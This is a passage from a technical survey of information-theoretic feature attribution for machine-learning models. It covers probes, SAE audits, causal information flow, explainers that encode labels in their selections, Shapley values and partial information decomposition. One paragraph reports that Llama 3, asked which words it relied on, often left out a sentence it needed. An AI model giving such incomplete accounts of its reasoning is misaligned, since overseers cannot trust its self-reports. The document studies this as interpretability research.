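The probes did worse than chance partly because they read only the final position in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about 30% of the pairs had a feature that never fired there but had a non-negligible attribution elsewhere. The probe then predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign. Llama's probes got just 35% right even though only one of its 23 pairs had this problem, so it doesn't fully explain the result. Probes that averaged over positions also overstated the attribution.

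Steering gave similar results. Guo and colleagues selected 380 feature-task pairs with large probe coefficients and steered in steps so small that the answer's probability typically changed by less than 0.1%. The attribution had the right sign every time, while the coefficients were typically 130–400 times too large. With steps of five times a feature's largest observed activation, however, the actual effect differed from the gradient-based attribution by more than half for most of the features FDFI had chosen.

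The score also affects which features one selects. In the "Turkish" example, the feature whose ablation raised the probability ranked 23rd of 39 on FDFI. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, although it changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd-ranked feature did.

In a broader test, Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten features per task, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. In every combination of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. The average advantage over probe coefficients ranged from 0.31 standard deviations of the log-probability in Llama to 2.14 in Gemma-2-9B. The attribution sets also had a larger effect than the FDFI sets in three models, but in Gemma-2-2B the effect of the FDFI sets was larger by 0.21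 standard deviations.

They chose this comparison after seeing the main results, and an ablation test naturally favors a score that estimates the effects of interventions. They also didn't test mutual information. The prompts in each group share an answer, so the probes measure how a feature varies with the model's confidence in that answer, whereas presence information measures how well a feature separates different answers. The percentages in the table may therefore not apply to presence information, although the proof does.

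Guo and colleagues conclude that firing statistics are useful for finding candidate features, but that claims about an intervention need evidence from that intervention. Morise's results fit this conclusion. Vectors designed from firing rates did steer models, but only testing could show how well.

### SAE features that never fire for their concept

An SAE feature can also look correct but have no effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) audited SAEs trained on a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Researchers often count a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature points in nearly the same direction, which here meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Bal presented each true feature on its own in 500 inputs, recorded whether the best-matching SAE feature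 fired, and then ablated and steered that SAE feature.

The audit compared a good SAE, which allows 4 active features at a time, with a deliberately poor one, which allows 13. In the first run, 17 of the 22 matches in the poor SAE (77%) never fired, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in the good one. The 77% is a share of all 22 matches, most of which failed the similarity test, although the abstract presents it as a share of the features that passed. In a second run with fixed random seeds and a single processor thread, 18 matches in the poor SAE passed the test, and 3 of those never fired. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and 2 never fired. All five of these matches that passed but never fired had similarities above 0.98, so they were not borderline cases.

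All five had the same cause. The network had stored two true features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single feature for that line. An SAE feature's activation cannot be negative, so it fired for only one of the two true features, and ablating it had no effect on the other. But steering along the negative direction raised the output for that other feature 143–310 times as much as it moved the remaining outputs on average.

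Bal also checked 83 hand-written concepts against a published SAE for GPT-2. Seven concepts had a match when the similarity threshold was lowered to 0.5, and one of the matched features never fired. Seven matches at one layer are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

The problem affects a ranking by joint information if Z and Δ measure different things. Suppose Z records whether a concept occurs in the text, and Δ comes from ablating the SAE feature matched to that concept. If that feature never fires, Δ is 0 in every text, so the concept looks like feature 3 no matter how much the model relies on it. Setting Z to 1 only when the SAE feature fires avoids the mismatch.

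### An early comparison using rules

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, compared selecting words by information with selecting them by effect. They trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into four topics (space, medicine, electronics and cryptography), then looked for if-then rules that reproduce its predictions. One rule assigns a post to electronics if the word "circuit" counts in favour of the predicted class.

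They coded each word in each post as 1 if increasing its weight would raise the score of the predicted class, −1 if it would lower the score, and 0 if the word was absent. This code combines presence with the direction of the effect, so its mutual information with a label is similar to I(Y; Z, Δ) but coarser. Unlike I(Y; Z, Δ), it uses the training labels instead of the network's predictions, and the code's sign refers to whichever class the network predicted.

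They kept 1,000 of 30,346 words, chosen either by this mutual information or by sensitivity analysis, which ranks words by the root mean square of the output's slope. The resulting rules reproduced the network's predictions with an average F1 score of 0.80 for mutual information and 0.79 for sensitivity analysis. The scores differed only for posts about space, where they were 0.90 and 0.86, respectively.

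The near-tie is weak evidence. Each score is the best of many runs, and a topic's scores had a standard deviation of 10–18% across runs. Both sets of rules also used the same coded words, so the version based on mutual information already depended on the network's gradients. Words that predict the network's output also score well on the test, whether or not the network uses them.

### When information equals causal influence

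The dispute disappears under certain conditions. Information flow, which Ay and Polani proposed in 2008, is the mutual information one gets by setting a feature's value instead of observing it. For a feature's presence, it is

I(Z → Y) = Σ P(z) Σ P(y | do(z)) log₂ [P(y | do(z)) / Σ P(z′) P(y | do(z′))],

where the sums run over z, y and z′. P(y | do(z)) is the share of inputs the model would label y if one added the feature to every input (z = 1) or removed it from every input (z = 0).

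The classifier that responds only to "boring" labels as negative 90% of the reviews containing "dull", but adding "dull" to every review would leave the share labeled negative at 50%. The presence information of "dull" is 0.058 bits, and its information flow is 0.

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues proved in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) that, in a model with independent factors, the mutual information between a factor and the classifier's output is the same whether the factor is observed or set. They train a network to generate images from a few hidden factors, such as colour and shape, and favour factors that have high mutual information with the classifier's output. Because the factors are independent by design, images of different colours don't differ systematically in shape, so observing a colour gives the same distribution of labels as setting it.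 They caution that the causal reading depends on these modelling choices, and that mutual information in general measures correlation.

Words in reviews are far from independent, so the equality doesn't apply to most rankings by presence. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* relaxes the independence assumption for concepts that are either on or off. It shows that the equality still holds for a set of correlated concepts taken together, such as the middle and bottom strokes of the letter E, provided the set is independent of all other factors. The equality may not hold for each concept in the set, so it doesn't justify scoring them one at a time. In tests on handwritten digits, some runs that wrongly assumed the concepts were independent gave high estimates of the information, although switching the concepts on or off rarely changed the label.

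### Conditioning on the rest of the input

Another approach measures what features add to everything else in the input. Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, score a set S of image patches by

I(X_S; Y | X_rest) = H(Y | X_rest) − H(Y | X).

The last term is the same for every set, so the method selects the patches whose removal leaves the label most uncertain. L2X instead selects patches that predict the label by themselves. If the patches don't depend on each other, the formula equals relative entropy distance, a causal measure that compares the model's normal behaviour with its behaviour when independent random values replace the selected patches.

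Conditioning on the other features removes the credit for features the model ignores, even without the independence assumption, which is unrealistic for photographs. If you know the rest of a review, including whether it contains "boring", then knowing whether it contains "dull" gives you no more information about the label. But when features are dependent, conditioning can also remove the credit for features the model uses. If the two words always occur together, you can tell whether "boring" is present from whether "dull" is, so "boring" adds no information either, although the classifier depends on it entirely.

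Panda and colleagues compared their method with L2X on three pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 8, T-shirts and shoes, and birds and trucks. They measured causal effect as the class's probability when the classifier is given only the selected patches, minus the class's probability when it is given equally many random patches. Their method scored higher at every selection size. On digits with four patches, the difference was small, with 0.351 for their method and 0.318 for L2X. On birds and trucks with 20% of the pixels, their method scored 0.078 and L2X scored −0.017, but L2X's result had a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. On these tasks, informative patches and causal patches seem to overlap considerably.

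In *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (*Entropy*, 2025), Li Tan also argues against plain mutual information. Tan derives the same formula from information flow, also assuming that the selected patches are independent of the rest, but estimates it in a new way. The method computes entropies from the eigenvalues of matrices that record how similar the images in a batch are, so it needs no decoder.

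The experiments cover 14 pairs of classes from three image collections and measure post-hoc accuracy, the share of images that keep their label when the classifier is given only the selected patches. Tan's method had the highest accuracy on every pair, ahead of L2X and INVASE, a successor to L2X that also determines how many features to select. It beat L2X by 1.1–1.6 percentage points on digits with four patches, and by 6.1–9.5 points on photographs with 20% of the pixels.

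These results show that the method selects useful patches, but not that the patches are more causal. Post-hoc accuracy measures whether the selected patches are enough to reproduce the label, which is L2X's own goal. Tan reports no direct measure of causal effect. Panda and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about causal effect, though it covers only three pairs of classes.

### Adapting the ranking

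The conditional effect information I(Y; Δ | Z) measures whether a feature's effect varies with the label. It conditions on the feature's own presence but not on the rest of the input, so it is not a version of these causal measures. Anyone worried about features the model ignores therefore has to choose how to use the two terms.

Reporting presence information and conditional effect information separately, alongside the mean absolute effect, loses the least information. In the bank example, an auditor can see the district name and also see that removing it changes nothing. But this gives several rankings instead of one, and comparing them takes time.

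One way to keep a single ranking is to order features by joint information and drop those whose mean absolute effect is below a threshold. The threshold has to be above zero because a removal rule can produce sizeable effects by itself, as with the comma that appeared to matter when a padding token replaced it. A reasonable threshold is the typical effect of words that should be irrelevant, measured with the same rule. This filter drops the district name and would also drop the silent SAE features that Bal could still steer. A feature just above the threshold keeps all its presence information, so one with a slight effect and a strong association can still rank first.

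Ranking by the conditional effect information alone gives no credit for presence, but it scores every feature with a constant effect 0. In a logistic regression with effects measured in log-odds, every word has a constant effect, so even the words that decide the label score 0. The mean absolute effect is a better choice for someone who mainly wants to know which features a model relies on.

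## Whether the effect only repeats the prediction

Conditional effect information gives no credit for a feature's mere presence, but the effect Δ and the label Y both come from the model's score, so anything that changes the score can change both. A sceptic can argue that part of I(Y; Δ | Z) comes from how the effect is measured, and that a high value may show only that the model's output is related to itself.

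*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as decomposing a single prediction into contributions from each feature. If these contributions add up to the score, the complete list of effects determines the label of every text, whatever the features are. The dispute is about whether a single feature's effect should count as informative.

An effect is informative only if it varies with the label, and it may not vary even though both come from the same score. Feature 4 raised the log-odds by 4 in every text that contained it, so its conditional effect information was 0. The question is therefore why an effect varies with the label.

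### A feature that supplies half of the score

The best reply to the objection is an example where the dependence between effect and prediction is the contribution we want to measure. Suppose every text contains the feature, and the score for "positive" is Δ + R, where Δ is the feature's effect and R is the score without the feature. Δ and R are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and the same variance. The model labels a text positive if this score is above 0.

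For normal variables, the effect's information about the score is −½ log₂(1 − r), where r is the share of the score's variance that comes from the feature. Here r is ½, so Δ provides 0.5 bits. The information grows slowly with r, reaching 2 bits when r is about 94% and 4 bits when r is 99.6%. *Information Theory for Personalised Explainable AI* (Karner, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, uses the same formula for linear models.

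Δ provides less information about the label, which depends only on the score's sign. If the effect is δ, the label is positive with probability Φ(δ/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of R and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Because Δ has the same standard deviation as R, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the label's average entropy given Δ is 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.721 bits. When Δ is unknown, the label's entropy is 1 bit, so Δ provides 1 − 0.721 ≈ 0.279 bits.

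| Share of the score's variance from the feature | Bits about the score | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.076 | 0.047 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.005 |

A feature's effect is informative about the label to the extent that the feature helps decide the label. Similarly, a committee member's vote predicts the committee's decision because the vote counts towards it, and it predicts less in a larger committee. If we subtracted this dependence as an artefact, we would be subtracting the feature's contribution.

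### Where the reply fails

The reply holds only if Δ refers to the same class in every text, contributions add up on the scale of the score, and the feature's effect does not depend on the rest of the text. Measured effects often violate one of these conditions.

The first fails if one measures each effect on the score of the predicted class. Feature 4's effect is then +4 in its 200 positive texts and −4 in its 200 negative ones. The sign determines the label, so Feature 4's joint information rises from 0 to 0.4 bits, the highest of the four features. Feature 2's falls from 0.212 bits to 0, because an effect in favour of the predicted class is now equally common with both labels.

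Explanations of single predictions have a related problem. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call a method class-dependent if its scores for an input change with the class being explained, as they do in LIME and SHAP. Such a method can give low scores to features that count against that class, so the top features make the class look likelier than it is. In their illustration, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but the chance appears to be 80% if the explanation omits "denies" from "denies chest pain".

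Seven class-dependent methods were tested on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When the methods explained the true label, their top features often predicted it better than all the features together, so the explanations had probably leaked the label. Explaining the model's predicted label instead prevents this leak on average, but can still exaggerate the predicted class for particular inputs.

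Their alternative, SHAP-KL, scores a feature by how much closer it brings the label distribution to the one the model gives for the whole input. It suits explanations of single inputs but would not help as a definition of Δ. When the model is nearly certain, SHAP-KL essentially measures the change in the log-probability of the predicted class, so the effect again depends on Y.

Measuring the effect as a change in probability violates the second condition, because the same contribution changes the probability less when the model is confident. Suppose a word adds 2 to the log-odds of "positive" wherever it occurs. The model is confident about the positive texts, with log-odds of 5, but unsure about the negative ones, with log-odds of −0.5. Removing the word lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.953 in the positive texts and from 0.378 to 0.076 in the negative ones. An effect of 0.04 therefore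 indicates a positive label, and an effect of 0.30 a negative one. If the word occurs in 400 of 1,000 texts, half of them positive, its effect adds 0.4 bits to the mutual information, even though its contribution to the log-odds is always 2.

The third condition fails when a feature's effect depends on other features. Suppose "good" sets the log-odds to +5, "bad" sets them to −5, and "very" moves them one unit further from zero. The effect of "very" is then +1 in every positive text and −1 in every negative one. If "very" occurs in 400 of 1,000 texts, and half of those 400 are positive, its effect adds 0.4 bits, even though removing it never changes a label. An independent, normally distributed effect with the same share of the variance would add about 0.007 bits. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that one can still compute contributions when features interact, but cannot detect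 the interaction from them alone.

A bad removal rule also breaks the third condition. Suppose that removing any word confuses the model so much that its new score is unrelated to the old one but has the same spread. Half of the variance of Δ then comes from the original score, which gives the same figures as the normal example, 0.5 bits about the score and 0.279 bits about the label. These figures are therefore the same whether a feature supplies half of the score or its removal scrambles the score.

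### Selections that encode the label

Researchers have documented a similar problem in methods that select features for each input, such as L2X. If S is the set that the explainer selects and X_S its content, the chain rule gives

I(Y; X_S, S) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; X_S | S).

The first term is the information in the choice of features alone, without their values. The explainer receives the whole input, so it can predict the label and encode it in this choice.

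In an example from Karner, an input has two features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. Neither feature alone gives any information about the label. An explainer allowed to show one feature can show the first when the product is +1 and the second when it is −1. The choice of feature then gives the full 1 bit of information about the label, and the value shown adds none. A reader would learn the label but nothing about how the model computes it.

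Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that trained explainers do this in practice. They let L2X select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its decoder still identified 96% of the digits. They then evaluated the same selections with EVAL-X, a predictor trained on random sets of pixels. Because the random sets don't depend on the label, EVAL-X cannot learn a code that links positions to digits.

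| Method | Accuracy with its own decoder | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy under EVAL-X is close to chance for ten digits. An image has 784 pixels, far more positions than are needed to encode ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also prove that methods that train the explainer and decoder together and penalize larger selections will select at most one feature at the optimum, if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes.

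REAL-X, which was proposed in the same paper as EVAL-X, trains its decoder on random selections so that the decoder cannot learn the explainer's code. EVAL-X trains its predictor in the same way, which gives REAL-X an advantage in the comparison. Two radiologists provided more independent evidence by ranking four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had the worst, 3.57.

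### Encoding when the choice alone is uninformative

A selection can also encode when I(Y; S) is 0. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) say in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that an explanation encodes if learning that the explainer chose the visible features changes the probability of the label for someone who already knows those features' values.

One of their examples has three random bits, a, b and c. The label equals a 90% of the time when c is 1, and b 90% of the time when c is 0. An explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. The choice alone is unrelated to the label, so the first term of the chain rule is 0. The value of a by itself matches the label only 70% of the time, which gives 0.119 bits of information about the label. Someone who also knows why the explainer chose a can predict the label 90% of the time, which gives 0.531 bits. The difference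 comes from c, which the explanation doesn't include.

Karner therefore splits the information in the other order, counting the visible values first and then what the choice adds to them. This order assigns 0.119 bits to the values and 0.412 to the choice, while putting the choice first assigns all 0.531 bits to the values. As with presence and effect, the order determines where shared information goes, and the values have to come first to detect encoding.

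EVAL-X can miss this kind of encoding. Only explanations that don't encode can get its best possible score, but an explanation limited to one feature may not be able to reach that score. In the example with three bits, EVAL-X gives the encoding explanation an average log-probability of −0.64 bits, and −1 bit to an explanation that always shows c and so doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues correct this by subtracting a penalty proportional to what the choice of feature adds to the visible values. With a large enough penalty, every explanation that encodes scores below every one that doesn't, but estimating the penalty in practice requires another trained model.

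REAL-X also encodes by this stricter test. Puli and colleagues built images in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour in every image. In earlier tests by Jethani and colleagues, where REAL-X could select several features, it always included this kind of deciding feature.

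Language models can also encode when they explain their own answers. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. Each review ended with either an instruction to swap the adjectives or a sentence that left them as they were. The researchers asked Llama 3 for the reviewer's opinion of the film and for every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the final sentence, which it needed to pick the right adjective.

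### When L2X encodes

Chen and colleagues published a theorem that seems to rule out encoding. It states that the best explainer chooses, for each input, the features whose values best predict the model's output. Karner found an error in the proof, which treats the probability of the visible values as the probability of the whole explanation. The two differ because an explanation also reveals which features the explainer chose. The theorem holds if the objective counts only the information in the values.

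Karner applied L2X to six linear models with 16 independent, normally distributed inputs to find out when encoding occurs. An input can raise or lower the output depending on its value, so knowing only which inputs were selected should not help predict the output. Karner trained one new network to predict the output from the selection alone and another to predict it from the selection and the values. When few inputs were selected in the first model, the two networks did about equally well, so nearly all the information came from the choice of inputs.

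In all six models, encoding was very strong as long as the selected inputs could not account for half of the output's variance. It stayed very strong for selections of up to seven inputs when all 16 had equal weights, and up to three in two models with six large weights. In those two models, encoding disappeared when L2X could select exactly six inputs, probably because one selection was then clearly the best for almost every data point.

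A choice of 3 inputs out of 16 can carry up to 9.1 bits, while values that explain half of the variance provide about 0.5 bits. Karner expected this imbalance to predict when encoding occurs, but the experiments did not support this. The half-variance rule has been observed in six small models, and it is unclear what would replace the squared weights in a neural network.

Karner also solved the corrected objective exactly for these models, and the resulting explanations showed almost no encoding. This required searching every selection, which is feasible with 16 inputs but not with hundreds. Two trainable fixes did worse. Training the decoder on random selections first, as REAL-X does, did not noticeably reduce encoding. The other fix added a network that predicts the output from the selection, and trained the explainer to make those predictions less accurate. This reduced encoding but made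 training unstable and the explanations less informative.

### Combinatorial shortcuts

Two papers from 2020 call the same problem a "combinatorial shortcut". *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an explainer that hides the first half of the features in positive inputs and the second half in negative ones. A decoder can then infer the label from which half is hidden, whether or not the visible features are informative.

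In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to attention weights, the numbers many language models use to weight the parts of their input. The largest weights sometimes fall on commas and full stops, even though people often read a large weight as a sign of importance. They argue that one cause is extra information carried by the pattern of weights, which later layers can use.

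Liang and colleagues try to prevent shortcuts with a second decoder that predicts the model's output from the features left out. They train the explainer to make this decoder fail. The approach should catch the half-and-half trick, because the features left out reveal the pattern as well as the selected ones do. It would miss the explainer in the three-bit example. When that explainer shows a, the hidden bits b and c provide no information about the label, so the second decoder fails, as it would for a good explanation.

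### From selections to effects

These experiments studied selections and attention weights, mostly from networks whose training rewarded any pattern that helped a decoder. None of them tested whether ablation effects encode the label. Δ is the difference between two scores, which nobody trains to predict the label, and Z records only whether the feature occurs, so no explainer chooses it. The results therefore apply to a ranking by I(Y; Z, Δ) only by analogy.

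A selection and an effect are analogous because both depend on the whole input, so each can carry information about features other than the one it appears to describe. The effect of "very" reveals whether the text contains "good" or "bad", much as the choice between a and b reveals c. The decoder q(Y | Z, Δ) will use this information regardless of its source.

The analogy is closer when a trained network supplies the effects. Some methods save time by training a network to output the coefficients of a simple linear model for each input. Jethani and colleagues warn that such a network can encode the label in the coefficients if its training rewards predicting the label from them. When learned coefficients are used as Δ, comparing them with real ablations on a sample of texts can help detect this problem.

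### Safeguards in measuring effects

Scoring the same class in every text prevents the effect's sign from changing just because the label changes. This returns feature 4 to 0 bits and feature 2 to 0.212 bits. Jethani and colleagues (2023) criticize class-dependent methods but consider them useful when the class is fixed for all inputs, for example to find which parts of a molecule raise the predicted chance that it stops bacteria from growing. With more than two classes, one can compute a separate ranking for each class.

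Measuring effects in log-odds instead of probabilities removes differences that arise only because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. The word that always adds 2 to the log-odds then has a constant effect, and so no conditional effect information. The effect of "very" still varies, because it changes direction in log-odds too.

Removing random features of equal frequency shows how much information any removal would produce. For a word that occurs in 400 texts, one can remove a different, randomly chosen word from each of those texts and recompute the conditional effect information. Using the same texts keeps the frequency and the split of labels equal. For an SAE feature, the comparison can use random features that fire about equally often. If removal scrambles the score as in the earlier example, both the word and its random counterparts will score about 0.11 bits (0.4 × 0.279),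 which rules out a special role for the word.

Drawing random words several times gives a range to compare against. Some of the random words will be informative, especially in short reviews, so the test is slightly too strict. It also can't rule out that a feature's effect reflects the rest of the text, because "very" would still score higher than most random words.

Measuring effects in altered contexts addresses that problem. This means placing a feature, as it occurs in one text, in several other texts drawn at random, averaging its effects there, and pairing the average with the original text's label. Y and Δ then no longer come from the same score. The effect of "very" averages out to about 0 whatever the original label was, so it provides no information. In the normal example, Δ does not depend on the rest of the text, so it still provides 0.279 bits.

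Averaging effects over random contexts works best for features that vary in strength, such as SAE features, whose activations one can copy between texts. A word is the same wherever it occurs, so its average effect is constant and its conditional effect information is 0 by construction. For words, one can keep the sentence and replace only the rest of the review. The new combinations must still read naturally, or the model's response to odd inputs will distort the effects again. Altered contexts also remove information from features whose effects properly depend on their surroundings, such as "surprising", which can be praise in one review and a complaint in another. A lower score on this test therefore shows that the effect depends on context, but doesn't show that the original measurement was wrong.

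## Redundant and interacting features

The joint information scores each feature separately, so it doesn't show how features overlap or combine. The sum of several features' scores can be more or less than the information they provide together.

Duplicate features are the simplest case of overlap. Suppose the words "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together, in half of all articles, and a news classifier labels exactly those articles "Asia". Each word's presence or absence determines the label, so each word scores 1 bit. The scores add up to 2 bits, although the label's entropy is only 1 bit.

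If either word is enough for the classifier, removing just one never changes its score. Both words then have a mean absolute effect of 0, like feature 3, even though removing both would flip every "Asia" label. A ranking that drops features with small effects would lose them. To avoid this, one can group words that nearly always occur together and ablate each group at once.

### An exclusive-or of two words

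In an exclusive-or, the label depends on whether exactly one of two features is present. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if it contains exactly one of the words "bad" and "not", and positive if it contains both or neither, and that each of the four combinations occurs in 250 of 1,000 reviews.

| Words in the review | Label | Log-odds of "positive" | Effect of "bad" | Effect of "not" |
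|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Positive | +3 | +6 | +6 |
| Only "bad" | Negative | −3 | −6 | 0 (absent) |
| Only "not" | Negative | −3 | 0 (absent) | −6 |
| Neither | Positive | +3 | 0 (absent) | 0 (absent) |

Half of the reviews with "bad" and half of those without it are positive, so the presence information I(Y; Z) of "bad" is 0. But its effect is +6 in the positive reviews that contain it and −6 in the negative ones, because removing "bad" has the opposite effect when "not" is present. The effect determines the label in the reviews that contain "bad", which are half of all reviews, so the conditional effect information I(Y; Δ | Z) is 0.5 bits. "Not" has the same scores.

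The two scores add up to the label's entropy of 1 bit only by coincidence. If the label depended on whether an odd number of three words were present, each word would score 0.5 bits, for a total of 1.5 bits. If "not" occurred in only 200 reviews, half of them with "bad", then "bad" would score 0.639 bits and "not" 0.2 bits, for a total of 0.839 bits, even though the two words would still determine every label.

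Like "very" earlier, "bad" gets its score from an effect whose sign depends on another word. The conditional effect information doesn't distinguish between them, even though removing "bad" always flips the label and removing "very" never does. Averaging effects over altered contexts would reduce both to 0, so this safeguard also hides genuine interactions.

### Conditioning on features already chosen

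One solution is to build the ranking one feature at a time. If S is the set chosen so far, the next feature is the one with the highest

I(Y; X_k | X_S) = I(Y; X_k, X_S) − I(Y; X_S),

where X_k is either feature k's presence or the pair of its presence and effect. "Hong" then gets 1 bit and "Kong" gets 0, or the other way round, depending on how one breaks the tie.

In the exclusive-or example, if X_k records only presence, the first word selected adds 0 bits and the second adds 1. A procedure that stops when no feature adds information would therefore select neither word. Including the effect in X_k solves this problem because each word then adds 0.5 bits.

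*A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) argues that conditional scores are strictly preferable to unconditional ones and proposes a forward selection algorithm that uses them. An unconditional score counts information that the chosen features already provide, and misses information that appears only in combination with them. This argument is good when the goal is a small set of useful features, but weaker when the goal is to explain a model. A reader who sees "Hong" at the top of a conditional ranking and "Kong" at the bottom might think the model treats them differently.

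### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them. For d features, the score is

φ_i = Σ_S w(S) · I(Y; X_i | X_S), with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!,

where S runs over every subset of the other features. With two features, this is the average of what a feature provides alone and what it adds to the other. "Hong" and "Kong" get 0.5 bits each, and so do "bad" and "not", whether or not one includes their effects. The scores always add up to the information that all the features provide together.

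SAGE, the method from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies Shapley values to the reduction in a model's loss when the model is given the features in S. It handles missing features with the averaging rule. With cross-entropy loss and an optimal model, the remaining loss is H(Y | X_S), so the reduction is I(Y; X_S), which gives the formula above.

Classifiers are rarely optimal for true labels, but a model is always optimal when Y is its own predicted label and its output is treated as a certain "positive" or "negative". The averaging over missing features must still account for their dependence on the other features. SAGE's sampling algorithm instead draws the missing features independently of the others. According to the paper, this makes the values reflect more of how the model works and less of the information in each feature. When the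 dependence is kept, a feature can get credit even if the model never uses it.

Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, found a way to get the same values with less computation. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and a common importance score adds up how much each feature reduces uncertainty where the trees split on it. They proved that this score equals the Shapley value above if all variables are categorical, uncertainty is measured by entropy, each split uses a randomly chosen feature, and both the data and the number of trees are unlimited. One could therefore estimate these values by training such a forest to predict a model's labels from the presence of words. The equality fails for ordinary random forests because they pick the best of several features at each split, so a stronger feature can keep a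 weaker one from being chosen.

Dividing credit among duplicates can change the ranking of other features. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, give an example with three independent yes/no features. The label is positive if the first is present together with at least one of the other two. The Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15 bits. Adding three copies of the first feature lowers its score to 0.15, which is also the score of each copy, and raises the other two features to 0.18, so they rank highest. A biologist who measured many proteins from one suspected mechanism would therefore see each of them drop in the ranking.

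### The largest contribution

Catav and colleagues propose taking the maximum instead of an average:

MCI_i = max_S I(Y; X_i | X_S).

Marginal contribution feature importance (MCI) can use mutual information or another measure of predictive power. It is the smallest score that meets two requirements. A feature's score must be at least as large as the predictive power the feature adds to all the others combined, and removing other features from the data must never raise that score.

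In the example, MCI gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 bits, however many copies of the first feature there are. "Hong" and "Kong" get 1 bit each. "Bad" and "not" also get 1 bit each from their presence alone, but including their effects lowers this to 0.5 bits each. The scores can add up to more than the total information, so they don't show how much information a group of features provides.

Catav and colleagues designed MCI for studying natural phenomena, such as which genes are associated with a disease. In that setting, two genes that carry the same information are equally interesting. They say that an engineer examining a model would want to consider only the features it uses. MCI is therefore better suited to auditing associations than to finding what drives the model.

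Computing MCI exactly takes time exponential in the number of features. Trying only some subsets gives a lower bound if the information values are exact. If the values are estimated, taking the maximum biases the result upwards, so it may not be a lower bound.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

A single number cannot show whether a feature scores highly alone or only in combination. Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that two features provide about the label into a part unique to each, a redundant part available from either, and a synergistic part available only from both. The parts must satisfy

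I(Y; X₁) = unique₁ + redundant,

I(Y; X₂) = unique₂ + redundant,

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic.

These three equations have four unknowns, so solving them also requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed many. But the equations alone determine the difference between redundancy and synergy, which is I(Y; X₁) + I(Y; X₂) − I(Y; X₁, X₂). This difference is +1 bit for the presence of "Hong" and "Kong" and −1 bit for the presence of "bad" and "not".

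*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) compares the main definitions. Those that never give negative parts all assign 1 bit of redundancy to the duplicates and 1 bit of synergy to the exclusive-or, but they disagree when a label is positive only if two independent words both occur. If each word occurs in half of all texts, each provides 0.311 bits alone, and together they provide 0.811. These three values don't determine how much of the information is the same for both words, so the redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits, and the synergy from 0.189 to 0.5.

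Two features can also be both redundant and interacting when the information they provide together equals the sum of what they provide separately. For example, when "bad" and "not" are scored by presence and effect, each provides 0.5 bits and together they provide 1 bit, as if their contributions were independent. In reviews with both words, either word's effect is enough to determine the label, so the words are redundant. In reviews with neither word, determining the label requires knowing that both are absent, so the words interact.

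PID also shows how the information in one feature's presence and effect overlaps. Van Santen and colleagues prove that all the non-negative definitions agree if one source adds nothing to the other. A feature's presence adds nothing to its effect if the effect is never exactly zero where the feature is present, since the effect then shows whether the feature is present. Under these definitions, Feature 1's 0.243 bits therefore consist of 0.125 redundant bits, available from either its presence or its effect, and 0.118 bits unique to its effect, with none unique to its presence.

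With more features, a full decomposition quickly becomes impractical. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that the number of synergy terms grows super-exponentially with the number of sources. Two methods reduce the result to three numbers per feature. One is PIDF, from *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (2024), which reports the information a feature shares with the target, how much of that is redundant, and the feature's contribution to synergy.

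The other method, Hi-Fi, comes from *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024), which measured dependence by how well features predict the target. Lazic, Barà and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic Quantification of High-order Feature Effects in Classification Problems*, adapted it to conditional mutual information:

unique = min_S I(Y; X_i | X_S),

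redundant = I(Y; X_i) − unique,

synergistic = max_S I(Y; X_i | X_S) − I(Y; X_i).

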